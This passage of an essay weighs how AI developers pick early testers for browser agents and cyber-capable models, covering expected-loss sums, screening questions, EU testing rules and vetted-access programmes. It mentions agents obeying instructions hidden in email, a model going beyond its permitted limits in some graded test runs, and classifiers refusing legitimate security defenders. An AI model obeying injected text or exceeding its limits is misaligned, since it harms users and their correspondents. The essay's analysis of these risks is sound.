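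Microsoft largely let its early users select themselves. It left the setting for background agents in Windows off by default and, as SecurityWeek reported, warned that only people who understood the security implications should turn it on. Understanding a risk helps users avoid it, but a security expert whose computer holds sensitive data still has a lot to lose. Microsoft also released Fara-7B, a small model that operates web pages. *Fara-7B* (2025) recommends running the model in an isolated environment, monitoring it, and avoiding sensitive data and high-risk domains, but Microsoft can't enforce any of this because anyone can download the weights.

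The four companies largely agree on which uses to avoid, but they have been much less willing to turn people away. In most of these previews, the user or the user's employer decides whether a setup is suitable.

### How much the choice of tester matters

An expected loss is the average loss over many repetitions of the same gamble. For a tester whose agent might encounter prompt injection, it is

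tasks × chance that a task meets an attack × chance that the attack succeeds × loss from a successful attack.

Suppose a tester gives the agent 150 tasks in a month, 1 task in 10,000 exposes it to an attack, and 10 per cent of attacks succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 150 × 0.0001 × 0.1, or 0.0015. If a successful attack would cost this tester $200, perhaps through an unwanted purchase and an afternoon spent changing passwords, the expected loss is $0.30. If the tester manages a company's payments and would lose $500,000, the expected loss is $750.

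| | Loss from a successful attack | Expected loss, 10% of attacks succeed | Expected loss, 1% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes tester | $200 | $0.30 | $0.03 |
| High-stakes tester | $500,000 | $750 | $75 |

Choosing the low-stakes tester reduces the expected loss 2,500-fold, compared with tenfold for making the defences ten times better. To match that with defences alone, the developer would have to lower the attack success rate from 10 per cent to 1 in 25,000, and it would struggle even to measure a rate that low. The developer can also choose a tester in an afternoon, whereas security researchers have not solved prompt injection after years of work.

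Both testers are equally likely to suffer a successful attack. A pilot with 1,000 testers of either kind would give the developer an average of 1.5 successful attacks to study, but the low-stakes group would lose $300 on average and the other group $750,000. The formula also works for the agent's own mistakes if the chance of a serious error per task replaces the two terms about attacks.

This argument assumes that both testers would reveal the same failures, which is often roughly true. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email will probably do so in a hobbyist's inbox as well as in a finance director's. The assumption is weaker when a failure depends on software that only the finance director uses, or when attackers prepare more carefully for a target worth $500,000. The argument also applies only to accidents. Where the main danger is misuse, developers may have good reasons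 to give critical organisations access first.

### Screening questions

People who are asked whether their setup is sensitive can easily say "no" without thinking. They are less likely to answer wrongly by accident when asked specific questions about their accounts and habits. These questions could be based on the terms of the expected-loss argument.

| Question | An answer that suits an early pilot | An answer that should rule the setup out |
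|---|---|---|
| Which accounts can the agent reach in this browser? | A secondary email address; a shopping account with no stored card | Work email; a company's live systems; an inbox that can reset a bank password |
| Can you undo what it might do there? | Documents keep old versions; orders can be cancelled | Payments, legal filings, messages to patients |
| Whose information will be on the screen? | Mainly your own | Clients', pupils' or patients' |
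| How would you notice if something went wrong? | You use the account daily and would miss a lost message | The agent works unattended in an account you rarely open |

Applicants can easily underestimate what an agent can reach. Many websites let people sign in through an email provider, so one account can give access to a dozen others that the applicant has forgotten. A good application form would ask which sites the applicant plans to visit and what someone with control of their inbox could take over.

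The questions about undoing and noticing belong together because some failures can be undone only if the tester notices them in time. Suppose an email service keeps deleted messages for 30 days. A tester who looks for a missing email after a week can restore it, but one who looks after six weeks can't, even though both truthfully said that deletions were reversible. Other harms can't be undone however quickly the tester notices them. If an agent sends a confidential document to a stranger, the tester can change passwords and apologise, but can't undo the disclosure. The only good protection is to keep such documents where the agent can't access them.

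Another reason to choose testers who notice failures is that the developer can't learn from an incident that nobody detects. In its instructions for organisations, OpenAI asked companies to report problems with Atlas, but the browser did not supply activity records to the tools that security teams use to search for unusual events. A small team using test data could perhaps keep its own notes, but a company whose entire workforce had the browser by default would find it much harder to establish what the agent had done.

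### Wrong answers and changing use

Self-declared answers are easy to collect, but a few wrong ones can make screening much less effective. Suppose that 1,000 testers say they have $200 at stake, but 10 of them actually have $500,000. At the loss rate in the earlier example, the expected loss is $297 for the other 990 combined and $7,500 for the 10. The average is about $7.80 per tester, so screening has reduced the expected loss about 96-fold instead of 2,500-fold. That is still far better than the tenfold gain from better defences. But nearly all the remaining risk comes from 1 per cent of the testers, so the developer would do well to focus on finding them.

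Some applicants will give wrong answers to get into the pilot. If the form rejects everyone with a work account, people will learn to leave theirs out. It is better to let these applicants take part safely, for instance by creating a new browser profile and connecting only a secondary email address. The developer could also check that the profile is new when the tester first opens the agent. Inspecting all of a person's accounts would be more thorough, but the developer would have to collect a lot of the private information that the inspection is meant to protect.

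Even an honest answer can go out of date, because a tester may start by asking the agent to compare headphone prices, find that it works, and a month later let it answer clients. New features may encourage this. On 29 September 2025, a month into the preview, Anthropic announced that its agent had become better at using Slack, Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs and GitHub, which many people use for work. When the company opened the beta to all Max subscribers that November, it added scheduled tasks and a mode in which a user approves a plan once and the agent completes it without asking again. A tester who had planned in August to supervise simple tasks might by then be running tasks unattended in a work account.

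The user guide now strongly advises against using the agent in work accounts with sensitive company data, and on sites that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, this rules out almost any inbox, yet email is one of the main uses Anthropic has advertised. When a product's instructions conflict with its most attractive features, most people will probably use the features anyway. Developers should therefore repeat the screening questions whenever they add an ability that makes failures more serious, instead of relying on what testers said when they joined.

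Developers can also change the starting setup. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, a later product page, the company gave its AI a built-in browser and made it the default for new users. Existing users stayed in their own Chrome, where they were already signed in to their accounts. New users presumably now have to sign in deliberately before the agent can reach a sensitive account, whereas earlier users had to remember to keep it out.

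### Harm to people who never agreed

Testers can accept a risk to their own money and data, but they can't accept it on behalf of the people who write to them. These third parties have no account with the developer and may never learn that a pilot exists. If each of 1,000 testers has messages from 200 people in their inbox, the agent could have access to messages from up to 200,000 people.

The expected-loss calculation should include losses to other people whose information is exposed. For example, a self-employed bookkeeper might personally lose only $200 in a successful attack but have the tax papers of 50 clients in their inbox. If a leak would cost each client $2,000, the total loss is $100,200 and the expected loss is about $150, of which the bookkeeper's share is $0.30. Someone who considers only their own share could apply in good faith and be an extremely poor choice, so the screening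 table includes a question about whose information will be on the screen.

Third parties can also lose some privacy even when nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's guide warns that the agent takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, which become part of the conversation and may include other people's private information. For example, a screenshot could capture a message about a friend's illness that the friend sent to the tester and did not choose to share with an AI company.

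One person's decision can also affect everybody who uses the same computer. When Microsoft previewed its Windows agents, only an administrator could turn the setting on, but this enabled it for every user of the device. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the setting also gave agents access to folders open to all signed-in users. In a family, a parent with administrator rights could therefore decide for everyone. Later preview builds required consent before an agent could use a person's main folders, such as Documents and Pictures, which gives the others some say.

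Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for everything the agent does for them, including the messages it sends and the data it accesses. This gives users a reason to be careful, but a tester may be unable to compensate a client whose tax papers leak. A developer can't ask 200,000 correspondents for consent, but it can exclude people with professional duties of confidentiality, such as doctors, lawyers and accountants, unless they use a separate profile. It can also promise to notify people affected by an incident and to pay for losses that the tester can't cover. The promise to pay would give the developer a financial reason to screen testers properly.

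### The economics of starting where damage is smallest

Economists have studied a similar choice at the scale of a whole society, which must decide how quickly to adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful, and where to start. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, such as education or media, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may have many harmful uses. If these harmful uses come to light (a "disaster" in the model), some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

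In the model, a sector should switch when

gain per year from switching > chance per year of a disaster × chance that the sector cannot switch back × loss if it cannot.

Suppose two sectors would each gain $1 million a year by switching now. The chance of a disaster is 2 per cent a year, and each sector has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to switch back if one happens. If the first sector would then lose $50 million, its expected loss is $500,000 a year, which is less than its gain, so it should switch now. If the second would lose $500 million, its expected loss is $5 million a year and it should wait.

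The second sector may not have to wait for ever, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. Suppose the 2 per cent comes from a 20 per cent belief that the technology is dangerous and a 10 per cent yearly chance of disaster if it is. After about 18 quiet years, the belief will have fallen to 4 per cent and the yearly chance of a disaster to 0.4 per cent. The expected loss then equals the $1 million gain, and the second sector can switch. (The full model also lets gains and losses grow with the technology.) Adoption therefore begins where damage would be smallest and spreads as confidence grows. Reversibility matters as much as the size of the damage, because the loss is multiplied by the chance of being unable to switch back. A low-stakes setup limits the damage and is easier to reverse.

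Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies will adopt a technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage, and may adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since a use can be profitable for a company and harmful to everyone else. In a pilot, the same incentive could lead a developer to favour prospective big customers over people with little to lose. The best remedy in the model is a separate tax for each sector. If that isn't possible, a government can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a disaster has become unlikely enough. Anthropic's request that people with sensitive setups stay out of the pilot was a voluntary and much weaker version of such a ban.

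For simplicity, the model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. If so, the only downside of waiting is that the benefits come later. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this assumption "lab learning" and examines the opposite case, in which people discover a harm only by using the technology.

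His model has two periods. Suppose that full use of an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also causes damage of 3 if the system is harmful, and that there is a 40 per cent chance that it is. The expected result of using it in the first period is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so a planner who ignored learning would refuse. But full use also reveals whether the system is harmful. The planner stops if it is, and otherwise gains 1 in the second period. If a future benefit counts for 90 per cent of a present one, the 60 per cent chance of that gain is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 now. The total is 0.34, so the planner should accept an expected loss in the first period to learn. With these numbers, learning raises the highest acceptable chance of harm from 33 per cent to about 49 per cent.

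This argument relies on being able to stop. If the planner can't reduce use after discovering the harm, a more cautious start may be better. With a 25 per cent chance of harm and the other numbers unchanged, the best plan is full use in the first period if it is reversible, but only about 78 per cent of full use if it isn't. (These figures come from solving the model's payoff equations. Two of the solutions printed in the January 2024 draft contain slips in the algebra.)

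Both assumptions about learning are partly right for a browser agent. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting is strong for weaknesses that a red team can find, but weak for those that emerge only in real use. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm is proportional to use, so a tenth of full use gives a tenth of the chance. A pilot is much more likely than that to find common faults. His argument therefore supports having some real users early, but gives little reason to have a million of them to find common faults.

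In *The right way to regulate AI*, an Oman Observer commentary for general readers, Gans calls for more small-scale experiments to identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. But his formal model treats all users as alike, so it can't be used to decide which testers to choose. Acemoglu and Lensman's answer is the better guide to that choice, as long as the people with least to lose can reveal the failures that matter.

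### What low-stakes testers do not reveal

The main drawback of choosing low-stakes testers is selection bias, the error that arises when the people or places studied differ from those the results will apply to. Someone trying an agent with a secondary email address may never open the accounting programs, patient records or shared company folders that later customers use every day. Attackers also have less reason to target such a person. The tester may check the agent's work less carefully than someone whose job is at risk, or more carefully because trying it out is a hobby. A developer can't safely assume that these differences cancel out.

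Trials of an energy conservation programme provide an unusually good measure of how misleading early sites can be. Opower, a company that worked with American electricity and gas suppliers, sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Suppliers tested the reports in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households in total, so the effect within each trial was well measured. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), the economist Hunt Allcott used detailed data from the first 10 trials to predict the savings in the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high.

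One reason he found was that suppliers in more environmentally minded areas tended to adopt the programme early, and their customers responded more strongly. Another was that suppliers sent the reports first to households that used a lot of energy, and so could save more, before extending the programme to others. Good randomisation within each trial and ten repetitions did not prevent the error, because the same kind of selection had produced all ten early sites.

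Saving energy is very different from resisting a hijacked email, so we can't assume that the error in AI pilots would be as large as the one Allcott found. But the same mechanism applies, and it may be stronger in a low-stakes pilot because the developer excludes the more difficult cases on purpose. Suppose that an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks in personal accounts and once in 1,000 in work accounts. A pilot restricted to personal accounts would suggest a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If 30 per cent of tasks after release involve work accounts, the true rate will be 3.7 in 10,000, and the additional failures will occur in work accounts, where they do the most harm. If even a small part of the pilot had involved work accounts, the developer could have measured the two rates separately and weighted them to match its future customers.

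The most direct remedy is to admit people with higher stakes in later cohorts, after fixing the faults that the first group found. Adding more people of the same kind is no substitute. When Anthropic went from 1,000 Max subscribers to 10,000, it gained a wider variety of personal setups, but probably few that were fundamentally different. Adding Team and Enterprise customers in December 2025 raised the stakes much more, and Anthropic let their administrators decide which sites the agent could visit. An organisation can manage these higher stakes by starting with one department and a short list of approved sites.

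Before that step, a developer can simulate sensitive accounts. A tester could use the agent in an imitation bank with invented money, or in a copy of a hospital booking system filled with fictional patients. The developer can then plant as many attacks as it likes, and they can succeed without hurting anyone. But people who know the money isn't real may approve a transfer they would otherwise have questioned, so the developer learns more about the agent than about its users.

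A more realistic option is the test environment that organisations often already have, a separate copy of their software for trying out changes before they reach the live system. There, a developer can test with the accounting program that a hobbyist doesn't have. OpenAI's advice on test data and production credentials also supports this approach. But companies tend to fill test environments with tidy, made-up records and cut them off from outside email, which is how many attacks arrive. A test that finds no problems there is therefore a better reason for a small, closely watched trial with live data than for a full release.

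### The EU's conditions for testing in sensitive areas

Sometimes a developer can't avoid sensitive uses, because the product is for them. Software that sorts job applications will eventually have to work on real ones. Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act lets developers test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. As adopted in 2024, the article covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and it applies from 2 August 2026. A general-purpose browser agent isn't on that list as such, but a version built to filter job applicants probably would be.

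The developer must submit a testing plan to the national authority for approval, and in many cases approval is automatic if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. A test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months, and can be extended once by another six. Participants must give informed consent, with a narrow exception for law enforcement, and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. The developer must report any serious incident and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test.

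Anthropic asked for testers whose accounts held little that could be damaged. Article 60 permits tests where a great deal is at stake, but requires that the outcome can be undone. A system that recommends rejecting a job applicant can easily meet this condition, because a recruiter can ignore the recommendation and read the application again. An agent that can send email would have more difficulty, since nobody can reverse a disclosure. It could meet the condition more easily if it prepared messages for a person to send.

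The consent rule also covers more people than the agreement a software company usually obtains from its customers. In a recruitment test, the applicants would plausibly count as participants along with the recruiter, because the system makes recommendations about them. A browser pilot does not get consent from the people the tester corresponds with. The closest substitute is for the tester to keep those people's messages where the agent can't access them.

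## Choosing testers when the danger is misuse

A low-stakes setup does nothing to prevent misuse. Someone with a spare laptop and an empty inbox could pass every screening question for the browser agent, then use a powerful hacking model to break into a hospital's network. The developer therefore needs to check who applicants are and what they intend to do, and to have some way to hold them responsible afterwards.

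A developer can't learn users' intentions from their requests alone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may own the code and want to repair it, or may be planning to attack the company that owns it. The request is worded the same way in both cases, so a classifier that blocks it also blocks defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models. An identity check can distinguish the two users, although a plausible applicant may still lie.

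Developers also have a reason to prefer organisations with a lot at stake. A model that finds software flaws does the most good where many people depend on the software, provided the owner repairs the flaws before attackers find them. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, defenders have little time and should start with the most important systems. The case for giving anyone early access is much weaker if attackers would otherwise wait many years for such a model, because each added tester gives them another way to get it.

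### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. By April, it was expanding the pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

Individuals and organisations can apply for OpenAI's trusted access, but they may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Applicants describe their security work, and the person who signs for an organisation must show a government-issued ID. OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists what the company considers: identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem". OpenAI can check identity against documents, but the last factor is a matter of judgement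 and probably favours applicants who are already influential.

Approved users get a model that refuses less. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared three levels of access. When a user asked for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or offered something safer, such as a program that checks for the flaw. For a verified user, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration but declined to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, prepared the live attack and tried it on a local test server. OpenAI said it had trained this version mainly to be more permissive, not to be much more skilled. Checking users therefore replaced some of the protection that refusals provide against misuse by the general public.

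In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity tasks, including checking whether attackers could exploit a flaw.

Users take on more obligations than ordinary customers. They should reserve a workspace (a shared team account) for internal security work. If the same workspace also ran a company's public chatbot, strangers could use a model with reduced safeguards. An organisation may give access only to its own staff and can't resell it without permission. Under its participant terms, OpenAI requires organisations to report suspected unauthorised use immediately and may end access at its sole discretion without a refund.

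The terms also include an indemnity. If someone uses an organisation's access in breach of the terms and a victim makes a claim against OpenAI, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs and damages, without the usual limits on its liability. This gives the organisation a strong reason to supervise its staff. But it may also deter some of the defenders OpenAI most wants to help, because a small water company might not survive a claim that a large bank could perhaps insure against. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to the indemnity. It is fair to make users pay for their own misuse, but less obviously fair to make them pay if the model strays onto another company's system against their wishes, which the clause could plausibly cover too.

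### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In return, partners would share information and good practice with one another as far as they could. Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

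In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, once each had met its security requirements. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. A regional hospital could never meet that standard, but it may benefit indirectly if its software supplier can, because the supplier's fixes reach every hospital that installs the updates.

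On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its verification programme for security professionals, which until then had covered less capable models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software |
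| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; each review involves the US government |

Anthropic requires more evidence for higher tiers. For Defense Access, applicants verify their identity, describe their work and confirm basic account security. For Red Team Access, organisations must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. They must also provide proof of expertise, such as professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

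Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of how much the access tier matters. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges and five attempts at each. Without verified access, its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 and the model completed 4. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34. Someone who obtains Red Team Access dishonestly therefore gains a lot. Even Defense Access, the lowest tier, lets some attacks through, which matters because Anthropic aims to decide applications for it in two days.

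Glasswing favoured organisations whose systems were important, but under the new tiers Anthropic considers what work they do. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the top tier. A newcomer must show that it is authorised to test such systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Existing Glasswing members move into the top tier without needing new approval for the models they already use, though some of them might not qualify under the new rules.

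### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched its scheme on 2 September with more than 650 partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). The scheme gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose technology many others rely on. Partners get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialised model, and CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws and writes fixes for them.

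Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give access only to their internal security, incident-response or penetration-testing teams (penetration testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission). They must track what each employee does with the model, and they may not share or sell access. They must also use phishing-resistant logins, which rely on something like a physical security key that a fake website can't copy. OpenAI requires such logins for its more permissive models, and Anthropic requires them for its upper two tiers, because verifying a person achieves little if a thief can take over the account.

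Applicants approach Google through their Cloud account team, so an organisation that doesn't already buy Google's computing services has an extra step. This may be convenient for Google, which can build on checks it has already made, but being a customer isn't evidence that an organisation is trustworthy or has important systems to protect.

### One model with two levels of access

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined a wide release with a small group of testers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported on 1 September that a broad release was coming soon, but only a limited group could use the model's full power. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported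 that OpenAI gave it first to selected Daybreak Red customers, including Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, and that by default it accepts automated requests only from approved networks.

This arrangement lets people use a model for writing or accounting while a few organisations test its most dangerous skills. It is also more exposed to misuse than Anthropic's first release of Mythos Preview, which the public had no authorised way to use, because anyone with access to Astra can keep trying to get round its refusals. OpenAI therefore has to rely on its public safeguards as well as its choice of testers.

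### When a government approves the list

In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners whose names the US government had approved. OpenAI said the administration had asked it to limit the release. According to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, officials had grown more concerned since Anthropic warned that hackers could use Mythos to attack critical computer networks. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order under which the government could vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before public release. Participation was voluntary, and officials were still working out the rules.

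OpenAI complied but objected to this becoming the "long-term default". In a fuller statement, which NDTV Profit published, it complained that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It said it had agreed because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. It also said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But it acknowledged possible unforeseen risks, especially if people combined the model with other tools.

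There is a reasonable case for involving a government, because intelligence agencies may know that an apparently respectable applicant works for a hostile state, and they don't make money from subscriptions. But OpenAI did not name the approved partners, so outsiders couldn't judge whether they were the people with the most to defend. Sol was also especially good at programming and biology, so restricting access to the list held back many users who had no interest in hacking. A government that can approve or reject each customer can also use that power to reward or punish the developer, and at the time the administration was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

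Security experts had made a different objection two weeks into another restriction. The government had ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had taken both offline. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, said he had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't share. If the same was true of Sol, limiting it to 20 partners would have delayed defenders without doing much to stop attackers. But Fable had blocks on cyber tasks, so his finding may not apply to Sol.

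The US government now has a narrower role in Anthropic's top tier. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Anthropic and the government jointly vet each member. This is easier to defend than the Sol list because the tier covers only the most dangerous work and Anthropic has published its conditions. But a European electricity company that wants to test its own grid at this level must still satisfy a foreign government.

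### Trusted people in dangerous places

A hospital's security team is easy to identify and has strong reasons to use a hacking model responsibly. But by the expected-loss argument for low-stakes testers, the hospital's live network is one of the worst places for an AI agent to make a mistake. Vetting the team reduces the chance of misuse but not the chance of an accident.

The newest models have not removed that chance. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber without the safety instructions it adds for real use, the model went outside its permitted limits in 0.07 per cent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. At that lower rate, a team that started 100 such runs a day would still see about one violation every two weeks. The added instructions should reduce the rate, but unfamiliar hospital equipment could raise it.

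A programme can trust the team with the model and still keep the model away from live systems. Suppose a hospital wants to check the software in its infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. The team copies the code into an isolated environment with no connection to real pumps, no patient records and no working passwords. The model searches the copy for flaws, attacks it to confirm they are real, and writes a patch. An engineer reads the patch, tries it on a spare pump and installs it when staff can switch back to the old version. The team can replace the copy if the model damages it, and the engineer has a chance to notice a faulty patch before it reaches a patient.

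This separation has limits. Testing a copy of the code won't reveal that someone left the default password on a pump in ward six, which a penetration test of the real network might. The team also ends up with a list of unrepaired flaws that would be extremely useful to an attacker. And the engineers may not keep up with repairs. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, or more than 1,000 a day. An hour of careful review for each would occupy about 130 people working eight hours every day. Anthropic has said that the bottleneck is checking and patching flaws rather than finding them. Reviewers under that pressure may start approving patches they haven't properly read.

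OpenAI's Codex Security, a tool for finding and repairing flaws, follows most of this procedure by testing suspected flaws in isolated environments and proposing patches for people to review. However, trusted access does not generally require this procedure. The reserved workspace keeps outsiders from using the model but doesn't prevent the model from reaching the customer's live systems. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI has added limits on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure, and ITPro reported that the company also planned to work with infrastructure operators to develop safeguards for their particular systems.

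Anthropic requires human review in at least two cases. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) describes it as a condition of the code-scanning service that Anthropic opened to eligible business customers in August. Security firms that use Claude for a client must also review the results before handing them over. In-house red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance, and organisations in the upper two tiers must control which outside networks their machines can contact. Below the top tier, Anthropic blocks tests of high-risk safety systems in real time. Together, these rules partly separate how much a user is trusted from how dangerous the setting is.

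The standards on Google's programme page cover who may use the model and how they log in. Flynn advertises patches that are ready to install within minutes, inside the customer's own secure cloud environment. Speed helps when attackers are also quick, but a hospital would be wise to add its own review before installing them on equipment patients depend on.

Anthropic says Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators. This advice makes sense for preventing accidents as well as misuse, because an electricity company can use that tier to analyse malware and confirm flaws without having an agent that is free to attack its control systems.

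### When access reaches outsiders

Within weeks of its release, Mythos Preview had reached people Anthropic had not chosen. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a private online group had been using the model regularly and had given Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg's account, added that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating the report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had no evidence that the access extended beyond one outside supplier's systems or affected its own core systems.

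Someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have been involved. If so, stricter vetting of the Glasswing partners would not have helped, because the weak point was on the developer's side. A developer should therefore count its staff, its suppliers and their staff among the people with access. The case also shows that hosting a model gives limited protection, because the developer can revoke access only after it discovers that the wrong people are using the model.

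The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of authorised people. Suppose that each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, deliberately or by losing control of an account. With 50 organisations and 25 users in each, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 12 per cent (1 − 0.9999^1,250). With 650 organisations of the same size, it is about 80 per cent. This is a good reason to cap the number of users, as Anthropic does. Leaks are likely in a programme large enough to be fair to small defenders, so it needs monitoring that can find them. All members of Anthropic's programme must normally let the company retain their data for this purpose, and OpenAI has warned that it may restrict its most permissive models for customers who want it to keep no records.

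### Favouritism and the fear of losing access

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Several launch partners sell security products, so early access could help them against competitors as well as attackers. OpenAI has also criticised small, hand-picked groups. In a statement to Nextgov/FCW for *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), it said it preferred broader access for trusted defenders. It has also argued that no company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that access should depend on objective checks instead.

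Anthropic's best reply is that large companies maintain software that everyone uses, so helping them first protects the most people. This was convincing in the first weeks, when the company could support only a few partners and knew little about the risks, but it becomes less so with time because small organisations can't always wait for a supplier to repair their systems. Both companies have since offered small organisations more help. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, and in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services. Anthropic also lets small testing firms without well-known accreditations qualify for Red Team Access if they have been registered for a year,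 employ two certified testers and can document recent work, among other conditions.

Money and clearer rules don't settle every complaint. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. Their complaint is fair if a downloadable model is nearly as capable as the restricted one. If it is much weaker, loosening the limits would give attackers capabilities they don't already have.

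Early users may also hesitate to criticise a company that can cut them off. OpenAI can end access whenever it considers this necessary for safety or for its business. Anthropic reserves similar discretion but ties it to activity that violates its policies. It is hard to know how much testers censor themselves, because those who stay quiet leave no evidence. OpenAI's May announcement quoted favourable comments from executives at Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk. The executives may have been sincere, but their companies also had a commercial interest in keeping access.

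The Stanford report on foundation models proposed a neutral release board in 2021, partly out of concern that developers would quietly use early access to reward admirers and drop critics. A board outside the company would choose the early users instead, and it could admit an academic who wants to study failures but isn't a potential customer. The board would need control over removing testers as well as admitting them, because a developer that can cancel accounts could still use that power to punish critics.

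A board would have its own difficulties. It would need confidential information about what a model can do and would have to decide within days when defenders are in a hurry. Its members would probably come from the same companies that want access. It would also need protection from governments, since the Sol list shows that taking the choice away from a developer doesn't make it neutral. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, but did not specifically propose that this body choose testers.

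Developers could adopt parts of the idea without waiting for a board. They could promise in their terms not to remove anyone for publishing criticism unless it reveals unrepaired flaws. They could also let someone outside the company hear appeals. Currently, applicants Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also makes the second decision.

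## Setting limits and collecting evidence

Even a well-chosen tester will eventually ask an agent to do something it gets wrong, so the developer also has to limit what the agent can do. Most limits reduce both the harm and the evidence the developer can collect from the pilot. Anthropic's browser agent started with permissions for each website, confirmation before certain actions, blocked categories of site, and a written safety guide.

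### What each limit stops and what it hides

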